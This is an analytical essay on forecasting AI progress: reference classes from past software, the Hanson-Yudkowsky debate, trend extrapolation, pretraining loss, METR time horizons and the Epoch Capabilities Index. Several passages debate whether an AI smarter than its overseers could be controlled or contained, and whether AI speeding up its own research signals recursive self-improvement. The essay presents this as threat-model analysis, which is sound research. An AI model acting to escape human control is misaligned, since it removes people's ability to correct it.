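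Control of a narrow program can fail if it does its task badly or a hostile agent takes it over. Except in weapons, doing the task extremely well adds little danger, even if nobody understands how the program does it. Most writers on AI risk fear great competence aimed at the wrong goal, and Hanson thinks this danger is concentrated in broad work such as investment, management, law and government.

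He compares AI that does broad work to organisations. Guilds, firms and government agencies have long had broad tasks, and some end up mainly keeping themselves going. Most of the harm falls on the people who start, join or depend on them. By analogy, customers of a poor AI matchmaker would go on bad dates and investors in a firm that an AI ran badly would lose their money, but other people would be largely unaffected.

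On the timing of safety work, Hanson argues that people mostly learn to control organisations by watching real ones go wrong. Someone who thought hard a thousand years ago about how to control a complex company would have achieved little, and it was not too late to start once such companies existed. He therefore suggests that people tempted to study AI control consider saving their money for later, or improving institutions in general, for example through futarchy, a system in which betting markets guide decisions.

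| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Innovation stays about as lumpy as today | Industries and economic sectors, by assumption |
| Jobs, firms and professions stay recognisable | Conway's law, a regularity about software and its makers |
| Most software does narrow tasks | A comparison between software and human workers |
| Narrow software fails by doing badly or by capture | Physical devices |
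| Failures of broad software stay mostly local | Organisations |
| Early work on control has limited value | The history of rulers, firms and agencies |

Only Conway's law comes from the study of software, and the essay uses it to draw a conclusion about organisations. The other steps may still be right, but the seventy-year history of software does little to support them.

The step to narrow software matters most because the later steps depend on it. Hanson gives a reason to split work up but doesn't show how far the splitting will go. The economies of scope that he credits with making firms large could also make programs broad. Suppose that writing a new narrow program costs 100 units, and that adding the nth task to an existing program costs 10 + 2n, because each added task makes the program harder to change. A developer should keep adding tasks until adding another costs 100, which happens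 at n = 45. If the penalty fell from 2 units per task to 0.2, the developer would stop at 450. Whether software is narrow therefore depends on how fast the cost of adding a task rises, which is the sort of figure Hanson hoped to collect in the first year of his project.

Some of Hanson's own points weaken the claim that failures stay local. He grants that coordination is slowly becoming worldwide, so "local" effects reach further over time. He also estimates that an AI economy might double every month, and thinks that wars and revolutions may speed up along with it. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, or between six and seven times a century. At one doubling a month, the same growth would take about seven months. If wars and revolutions kept pace, humans would go through a century's worth of them in that time. Hanson says that people who do not speed up with the world face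 larger risks unless they ally with someone who does.

In a note he added a few days later, Hanson compared loss of control to the "agency costs" of an organisation, the waste and cushy jobs that accumulate when people act for others. These costs take a larger percentage in larger systems, yet over time humans get more of what they want. A reader objected that the worry had always been about an AI that pursues its goals relentlessly, not one whose goals drift. This is a good objection, because we expect waste from people who would rather take it easy, but we can learn little from the analogy about agents that would not.

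Hanson's own account of software rot also counts against leaving control until later. He says in the essay that later improvements are harder to make mainly because design features become entrenched, but that control can be worth a lot of effort. If large, heavily modified programs are the hardest to change, though, that effort will be greatest in the broad systems where he thinks control matters. His advice to wait also rested partly on his forecast that AI was centuries away.

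### Many parts and small steps

The 2017 essay assumes ordinary lumpiness. Hanson argued for this assumption in April 2016, when he told Open Philanthropy that biological, economic and software systems with very many parts typically improve through small changes to many details, and seldom through one central change of design. He thought the brain was probably the same. He also pointed to Google, whose advances in software gave it a large lead in its own industry, but a small one compared with the world economy. No innovation lets one firm outcompete every other firm.

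Rivals also copy innovations or trade for them. During the Industrial Revolution, Europeans were better than others at producing innovations, but the innovations spread because Europeans needed to trade with the rest of the world. Hanson concluded that one AI could gain a decisive advantage only if it needed nothing from anyone else. He did allow that a large community of varied AIs that communicated with each other might advance quickly through something like human cultural evolution, although computers had long been able to share knowledge easily without this happening.

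Open Philanthropy's staff held a more careful version of the view Hanson was attacking. They found it more plausible that a few insights would let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in many areas, and did not think those insights would directly improve its performance. The finished system might then be as complicated as Hanson thinks a brain is, even though only a few learning algorithms produced it.

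The main disagreement is about where a program's details come from. In ordinary software, programmers write the details, so a program with many parts takes many contributions, and the number of parts is a fair guide to how much progress will come in large jumps. If a learning process produces the details, the number of parts is no longer a good guide. Assuming that features stay distributed as they are therefore also assumes that programmers will keep writing the details.

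Brian Tomasik shares Hanson's view that AI will consist of many parts. His default assumption is that present trends will continue. He thinks the future will probably bring surprises, but that people should keep this default unless they have strong reason to expect a specific difference. Today's computers have programs for particular jobs and others, such as operating systems and firewalls, that coordinate or monitor them. He expects this arrangement to continue at greater speed and complexity, with automation spreading through specific tasks like driving and through the control of other automated systems. He contrasts this with flight and nuclear weapons, which depended on insights into relatively simple principles of physics and so could arrive abruptly.

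He illustrates his gradualism with a calculation. Take an economy that is the sum of 100 equally important components. In one year, one component grows by 10,000 per cent, which multiplies it by 101, and the others grow by 2 per cent. The total is multiplied by

0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.01 + 1.0098 ≈ 2.02

Tomasik rounds this to "merely" 2. The arithmetic is right, but a doubling in a year is odd evidence for gradual change. At the 2 per cent annual growth of the other components, doubling would take about 35 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classes an advance as a moderate discontinuity if it brings 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate at once. The example is meant to show how an extreme jump gets diluted, but the diluted result is still a jump by this scale.

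The fast component began as 1 per cent of the economy and makes up half of it after one year of 10,000 per cent growth. If it grew by 10,000 per cent again the next year, it would multiply the whole economy by about 51. The slower components hold down total growth only while the fast component is small, so the argument needs a reason why the fast growth would stop.

Tomasik would have done better with different arithmetic, because he says that cognition comes from large numbers of components interacting in complex ways, and the effects of interacting components do not simply add up. If more engines are of little use without more wheels, a hundredfold increase in engines alone does not do much.

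| How the 100 components combine | Total after one year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| They add up, as in Tomasik's example | 2.02 | 102% |
| They multiply, each raised to the power 0.01 | 1.07 | 7% |
| The slowest component sets the total | 1.02 | 2% |

Growth of 7 per cent would still be notable, but not explosive. The case for gradual progress therefore depends much less on the number of components than on whether improvement in one can substitute for improvement in the others, which the history of software doesn't settle for AI.

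### Which past cases are similar enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the assumption made so far that past software is the right thing to compare AI with. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a podcast transcript, Harris suggests that well-behaved AI might contain bad AI piecemeal, as an extension of today's fight against malicious code. Yudkowsky answers that this does not scale. He calls keeping out small pieces of code and keeping out something smarter than oneself "totally different realms", and says that improving anti-virus software will not produce a defence against superintelligence.

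Tomasik replies that the gulf is large but that AI will probably cross it in steps, and that tools for monitoring and debugging AI will improve along the way. He notes that surveillance has already worked against agents of human intelligence. The East German secret police, counting part-time informers, had one agent for every 6.5 people. The precedent is grim, as he acknowledges, and it is limited because Yudkowsky was talking about watching something cleverer than the watchers.

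The two camps have long argued over comparisons of this kind. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange, answered Yudkowsky's claim that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. Yudkowsky wanted data close to independent draws from one distribution. Hanson thought that useful comparisons needed much less, and proposed one with past cases in which someone predicted an event and said it was unlike anything that had happened before. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) still begins from much the same choice, between AI as another general-purpose technology like electricity and AI as a singularity after which familiar trends may stop being useful.

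Yudkowsky gave his fullest reason in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that the outside view works for cases like the Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they usually did. Each essay is like a ball from a barrel that many similar balls have already come from. The new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other, and the forecaster has chosen them all by the same criterion.

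AI fails this test, Yudkowsky argues, so people end up playing "reference class tennis", in which each side chooses its own class of past events to compare AI with. One writer dismissed talk of a coming intelligence explosion because prophecies of a new world have always failed. Hanson chose the few occasions when the world started growing much faster. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and he would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too conservative.

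Hanson's growth figures leave much room for judgement even within one class. As Yudkowsky reports them, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, that of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. These doubling times shrank by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57. Applying the same factors to 15 years gives a next doubling time between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's extrapolation as one to two weeks, the 2017 essay gives a month, and Hanson's 2023 post, discussed in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, gives every few months or faster. The forecasts are close together by the standards of this subject, but they rest on four cases.

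Hanson's favourite comparisons all suggest that AI will advance in small steps. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) cites Marx and Engels's prediction that one monopolist would dominate each industry and that these monopolists would merge into a few giant firms. Capitalist economies did not develop that way, so he doubts similar forecasts about AI.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their 2008 blog debate, includes a more specific case. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart saw that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if better tools could ever let one group get far ahead of the rest of the world, Engelbart's team was a good candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.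 Hanson did not think a few more insights would have saved it, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky instead argues that Engelbart failed because his output fed back too weakly into his team's own ability, whereas a better brain improves the thing that does the improving. He prefers the evolution of the human brain as a comparison. In the podcast he argues that as human brains grew, each increase brought a larger gain in fitness than the last, so intelligence did not become harder and harder to obtain. Harris adds that human brains are nowhere near 40 times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet what humans do exceeds what chimpanzees do by a far larger factor. This evidence suggests that a modest change in design can produce a very large jump in ability.

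*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports on a search by AI Impacts through 37 technological trends, which found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress on the old trend. The project's summary figures, which cover 38 trends, include 39 jumps of at least a century across 15 of them, whether or not they were clear breaks from the earlier pattern. Jumps are more common in this sample than in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts collected cases of potentially discontinuous progress.

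| Past cases | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and industries | Leaders emerge within an industry, not across the economy | Many small advances, with leads confined to one field |
| Engelbart's team | Tools helped to improve tools, without a runaway | Many small advances from a large community |
| Technologies examined by AI Impacts | Ten large, clear jumps in 37 trends | Mostly steady, with a real chance of one big jump |
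| Changes in the growth of the world economy | A few, each to a far faster pace | A rare, sharp speed-up shared by many producers |
| Human brain evolution | A modest change in size, a vast change in ability | One large jump, perhaps in one place |

All the entries in the last column are outside views, so a forecaster who claims to take "the outside view" has already made the important decision, which is the choice of reference class. Yudkowsky suspects that people usually look for the class that gives the answer they wanted. Hanson replied in the comments that some comparisons are better grounded than others. He prefers categories that a large intellectual community has already found useful, so he uses industries and innovations instead of "intelligence" and "self-improvement". This rule sensibly discourages people from inventing categories to suit their conclusions, but it also favours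 whatever resembles the past, since people can only have tested a category on things that already exist.

In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Liron Shapira argues that if a forecaster has to reason about causes to decide which trend applies, it is unclear what the trend adds. His example is the question of whether a single 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction. It would be absurd to answer from the historical pace of economic change, but we know that this pattern is irrelevant only because we have already thought about how bombs work. Hanson replied that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating rates and was appealing only to uncertainty. Both objections are fair. Choosing a reference class requires causal reasoning, but it is hard to estimate how fast or how large a change will be without numbers from the past.

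During the 2008 debate, Hanson partly addressed this problem by listing fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap widens when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when a head start makes the next win easier. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they need to buy from each other. Hanson uses the list to explain why the gap has varied so much through history. One form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers, mainly, he thinks, because information had become leakier. With factors like these, people can examine how quickly AI developers copy each other instead of arguing over whether AI is "like" farming.

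### Combining classes

Luke Muehlhauser offered a simpler solution in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). Forecasters can use several reference classes instead of one, weight each by how relevant it seems, combine the results, and then adjust for anything they know about the particular case. People choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city in a similar way, by considering reviews, a friend's opinion and their own taste. He also proposed that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because "the" hides the choice of reference class.

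Combining does not remove the judgement, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the question is whether a single advance will account for most of the progress to general-purpose AI. Ordinary software suggests a probability of 2 per cent, past technologies 25 per cent and brain evolution 80 per cent. With weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the combined answer is

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.80 ≈ 0.17

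Weights of 30, 30 and 40 per cent give 0.40. In the first calculation, brain evolution has a tenth of the weight but supplies nearly half of the result. A forecaster who favours ordinary software therefore needs to take care even with comparisons that seem far-fetched, because a small amount of belief in one of them can account for much of the answer. Still, the forecasters now disagree about stated weights, which is easier to work on than a disagreement about analogies.

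The weights can also differ from feature to feature. Ordinary software is a natural comparison for the cost of maintaining the code around an AI system, since engineers maintain that code much as they maintain any other. It is a worse comparison for how suddenly new abilities appear. Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argue as if one reference class had to be used for every feature.

### A draw that is not random

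Even if a forecaster settles on software as the class, Yudkowsky's barrel requires that the new case and the old ones be chosen by the same criterion. A student's next essay meets this condition, but a single program able to do most paid jobs does not, because anyone who asks about it has picked it out for its scope. Estimating its features from a random sample of programs is like estimating the height of a basketball team from a sample of passers-by. In the invented economy above, only the ten broad programs could be relevant evidence, and even they probably aren't.

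Hanson can avoid part of this objection because, in his scenario, many programs together do nearly all jobs, and each can be narrow. But existing software isn't a random sample either. Hanson notes that people tend to first automate the tasks that units much smaller than a brain can do. Existing software therefore covers the tasks that were easiest to automate, and the jobs left for general-purpose AI are the harder ones. The programs that do them may be narrow and still have unusual costs and sizes.

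Even if the distribution of scope never changes, the broadest program can keep getting broader because people write more programs, so persistence alone doesn't justify predicting that no very broad program will appear. Suppose the share of programs that handle more than x kinds of task is 1/x. Among 1,000 programs, we would expect one to handle more than 1,000 kinds of task. Among a million programs, we would expect one to handle more than a million, although the typical program would be no broader than before.

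The forecast then depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. If people's heights average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of a thousand people would be about 197 centimetres and the tallest of a million about 208. If the scope of programs were distributed in the same way, the broadest program of the future would be only slightly broader than today's broadest.

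## Method two: continue past trends

A forecaster who thinks software is changing can measure how fast and assume the change will continue at the same rate. The forecaster picks a feature that someone has counted for years, chooses a scale, fits a line to the past values, extends it to the date in question, and states how far off the forecast may be.

The choice of scale can change a forecast greatly. On an ordinary scale, a straight line means that a feature grows by the same amount every year, and on a logarithmic scale it means growth by the same percentage. The Linux kernel had 1.2 million lines in 1999 and 6.9 million in 2009. Extending this trend from 2009 on an ordinary scale adds 0.57 million lines a year and gives about 17 million for 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the kernel grows by 19 per cent a year and reaches 135 million. The actual count in November 2026 was 31.4 million, so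 the first forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 and the second too high by a factor of 4.3.

Two points cannot show which scale is right, because a line fits them perfectly on either. A longer record allows a test, and Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, ran a good one in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It took eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, and fitted each to the early part of a record of AI ability. It measured how far each curve missed the later points, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is better than asking which curve passes closest to the old points, since a flexible curve can follow the past closely and go badly wrong just beyond it. But the record was short, so the test mainly compared errors six months ahead, and a curve that does well at six months can still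 fail at ten years.

### How wide the range should be

Statisticians have a standard formula for the error of a forecast from a straight-line fit:

error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the typical distance of the past points from the line, n is the number of points, t is the date of the forecast, t̄ is the average of the past dates, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the past dates from t̄. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new value, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the line exactly. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope, and it grows as the forecast date moves away from t̄.

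Suppose a forecaster has one measurement a year for 20 years on a log10 scale, and s is 0.2, so a typical point is off the line by a factor of 1.6. Then t̄ is 10.5 and Sxx is 665.

Year 21: 0.2 × √(1 + 0.05 + 110.25/665) ≈ 0.221

Year 40: 0.2 × √(1 + 0.05 + 870.25/665) ≈ 0.307

For a 95 per cent range with 20 data points, the forecaster multiplies these by 2.10 to get 0.463 and 0.645. The results are logarithms, so the true value should lie within a factor of about 2.9 of the forecast at year 21 and 4.4 at year 40.

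The formula's range for a prediction twenty years ahead, as long as the whole record, is only slightly wider than its range for one year ahead, which is suspicious. The ranges are this narrow because the formula assumes that the same line continues and that each year's deviation from it is independent of the last.

Software often violates the second condition. A program's size this year starts from its size last year, so if a redesign removes a third of the code, that code doesn't come back the next year. If each year's unexpected change is permanent, and yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log10 scale, the standard error of a forecast h years ahead is 0.2 × √(h + h²/19).

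| What happens to each year's surprise | 95% range one year ahead | 95% range twenty years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| It has gone by the next year | Factor of 2.9 | Factor of 4.4 |
| It stays in the total | Factor of 2.7 | Factor of about 490 |

Checking the two descriptions only against next year's value would reveal little difference between them. One warning sign is a run of several years on the same side of the trend line, which suggests that surprises last.

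Even the wider range does not allow for a structural break. Suppose the feature grows by 0.1 a year on the log10 scale, or about 26 per cent, and the pace halves after year 20. The old line predicts hundredfold growth between years 20 and 40, but the feature grows only tenfold. The forecast is then too high by a factor of 10, well outside the range's factor of 4.4, and the first twenty points contain no sign of the change. To allow for such breaks, a forecaster has to estimate how often they happen in comparable trends, which brings back the problems of choosing a reference class.

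### What the lines showed in 2015 and in 2020

In 2015, someone extending the trends of ordinary software would have forecast larger programs that relied more and more on code written elsewhere. The direction of that forecast has held up, though the Linux example shows how little it would have revealed about amounts. They would also have expected people to write the rules. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes an influential 2013 economics paper in which Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, a claim that learned programs soon made false.

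Extrapolating from past AI research worked little better. Most of the successes between 2012 and 2019 came from training a network on labelled examples to make one kind of prediction, so a popular view in economics was that AI would make prediction cheap. Erdil points out that Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI systems could do, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, has no entry for question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025.

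Continuing a trend can't predict a feature that doesn't exist yet, because there is no data to fit. Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist, wrote that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student could after a month of a first programming course. A trend line through programs' performance up to then would not have been useful, because every point was close to zero.

A forecaster in 2020 had a better starting point. GPT-2 was already more general than earlier programs, and GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples. By extending this trend, the forecaster would have predicted a single program that handles more kinds of task as its makers train it on more text. That prediction would have been right about breadth, unlike one based on counting narrow programs. But the forecaster would have had no reason to expect reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September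 2024. Developers train these models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers, and the models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

A forecaster in 2020 could also have extended the trend in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ordinary software isn't trained, so its history contains no such trend. Erdil puts the most advanced systems at about 10^24 FLOP around 2023. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. If the two figures are comparable, compute per model grew less than a hundredfold in three years, or at most 4.6-fold a year. McCandlish added that better algorithms account for much of the recent progress, so a forecaster who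 used compute to predict ability would have underestimated that progress.

Growth in the supply of computing power has already slowed once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since. Over three years, the 2023 pace would multiply quarterly additions by 216, and the later pace by about 16. A forecast that extended the 2023 pace for three years would have been right that growth would stay rapid, since even the slower rate is a doubling every nine months, but it would have overestimated quarterly additions by a factor of about 14.

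The range of tasks is the hardest of these features to extend, and assuming it stays fixed can determine the forecast. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages, and 23 per cent of those would be profitable to automate, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Cutting the cost of these tasks by 15 per cent raises productivity on them by about 17.6 per cent, and 4.6 per cent of that is 0.8 per cent. Erdil thinks this is a fair estimate for "LLMs, but better". But if the share of affected tasks rose from 20 to 60 per cent and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the result would triple.

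### A line that bent in 2026

Developers of language models have tracked *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, for years. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right piece, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 per cent.

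OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. All the models were tested on the same text, taken from OpenAI's own code and kept out of training. Soon afterwards, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

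A forecaster who extended this trend at the end of 2025 would have been far off. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had a loss of about 0.90. At 0.022 a year, the loss would take more than six years to fall to 0.76, but OpenAI reached that level in 2026. Pachocki expects important new abilities when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. The predicted date for that depends on which part of the record the forecaster extends.

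| Part of the record | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| Whole record, GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model | About 0.06 | About 1 year |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | Under 5 months |

Which row to use depends on why the trend changed. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and less to AI doing the work, though he says AI has contributed to the design of the newest models. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), gives a more specific explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If that's right, the fast fall comes partly from a backlog of research, and the middle row is the best guide once the backlog has run out. If AI is increasingly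 doing the research, even the rate in the last row may be too slow.

The bend could also be partly a measurement error. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so such a change could have made progress before 2026 look slower than it was. Thezvi doubts that this explains the shape, and the fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 came well after the change.

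The loss cannot keep falling at a constant rate. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in under five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every piece of text with certainty. Nobody knows how far above zero the lowest achievable loss is. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach that limit, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in ability.

### What a point on the line means

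Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out most of what people want to know. According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation; GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning; and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. He says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels, and he does not know which abilities will appear in the next range.

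Critics of AI companies agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on it. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line which has been steady for many years often holds for another year or two. But nobody knows which abilities correspond to a given height on the line until they run the model.

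The loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan (2026) made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response for Anthropic that included the company's own loss curve. Some of the figures are in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one number.

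| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with practically the same loss differ by up to 22 points, and the model with the lowest loss comes third. Reinforcement learning caused these differences. Someone forecasting ability from loss alone would have expected almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3, and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above both reasoning models.

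METR's time horizon is closer to real work but has a milder form of the same problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR had found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Starting from GPT-5, that pace gives 5.4 hours for February 2026, less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving few that could set an upper limit. The trend's 5.4 hours is just inside that range, so this estimate alone couldn't show that progress had sped up.

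Forecasters also disagree about the shape of this trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proposed a rival curve with an inflection point, after which growth slows, and argued that the exponential forecasts are fragile. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the benchmark tasks. He compared the extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and found that the models managed much shorter tasks in real research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Benchmark tasks need answers that a machine can mark, so they tend to be tidier than real work. The benchmark trend may therefore be real but still a poor forecast of how much work the software can take over.

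Erdil would use trends only for tasks that AI can already do at least minimally. For other tasks, he would estimate the difficulty, using the brain as evidence of what is possible. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a system whose learning algorithm is as good as the brain's. He expects AI to do best where it has plenty of data and where evolution did not give people a very efficient method. In March 2025, he therefore expected scientific reasoning to be more open to automation than a well-known study of language models had suggested. By late 2026, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics. One success doesn't establish the method, but no trend line available in 2015 could have produced this prediction.

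### Hanson's estimate of 2012

Robin Hanson's best-known use of the trend method went wrong in the choice of what to count. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that in twenty years the areas of AI he knew best, those to do with probability, had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a large advance. He then asked other researchers the same question about their own subfields, and most answered less than 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

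If 5 to 10 per cent of the distance takes twenty years, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years at the same rate. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and called this an outside view.

The units are the weak part. A line of code is a poor unit, but two people can count the same file and agree. A researcher's estimate that a field is "five per cent of the way to human level" depends on where the researcher thinks the end is, and on whether the last steps are as long as the first. The same estimate is consistent with very different arrival dates. If a field covered 5 per cent in twenty years, the other 95 per cent takes 380 years at a constant speed. If the total distance covered doubles every five years instead, the field needs log₂ 20, or about 4.3, more doublings and arrives in about 22 years.

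Whether progress is speeding up therefore matters more than the percentage, and survey answers on this differed. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that 44 per cent of those who answered that question for Hanson said progress was accelerating, compared with 67 per cent in a larger survey of AI researchers in 2016. The same method put the time to human-level AI at 372 years using Hanson's survey and 36 years using the 2016 survey.

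Researchers also give much earlier dates when asked directly when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* lists possible reasons. People asked how far a field has come may extrapolate from the record, as Hanson intended, while people asked for a date may imagine the path ahead. But people may also use different scales for the two answers, or both questions may be too hard to answer. Events since 2012 favour the earlier dates, and suggest that experts' impressions of their own subfields were a poor basis for extrapolation.

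Ray Kurzweil extrapolated a trend that can be measured directly, the growth in computer hardware known as Moore's law. In 1999 he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations a second and forecast human-level AI for 2029. That looks far better today than a date centuries away, because later methods turned out to use enormous amounts of computing power. Hanson had instead extended judgements about how much researchers had achieved with the hardware and methods of their time. But Kurzweil had to decide for himself that computing power was what mattered, since he could not have learned that from any trend.

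### A trend that has mostly held

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the closest thing to a long record of how capable general AI models are. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen nearly linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that.

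Epoch AI's trend line for the older kind of model gives an index score of 134 for mid-December 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 129 to 139, but o1 scored 142.7. Extended to November 2026, the old line reaches about 146. A forecast based on it would now be 28 points too low, equal to more than four years of progress at the old rate.

A forecaster who switched to the new line did well. Epoch AI fitted it to the record-setting models up to June 2026, and its forecast for 12 November 2026 was 168, with a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, at the top of the range. That put it six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was also within the range. As Bogaart and colleagues note, Fable's score alone is not enough to show another break.

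Some of the index's regularity comes from averaging over companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still running in 2026, separates the index by developer. OpenAI's models and Anthropic's each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The combined record shows one break because OpenAI led after its speedup and Anthropic caught up after its own. Someone extending the industry's trend line was therefore extending OpenAI's.

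The newest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was just getting the gains from reasoning later than OpenAI had. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with only the public models, only the largest ones or only one family, and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before. A one-off gain from a new training method should be followed by another steady trend, whereas AI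 that speeds up its own development should keep making the trend steeper.

The index also covers some abilities better than others. Epoch AI compared four measures and found the 2024 break in three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a machine can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The date of the break is also uncertain, since an earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

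The new line reaches 174 around the middle of April 2027. If it still holds, the record should stay close to Fable 5.2's score until then. A model that scores well above 180 before spring 2027 would be good evidence that the line has bent again.

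## Method three: infer some features from changes in others

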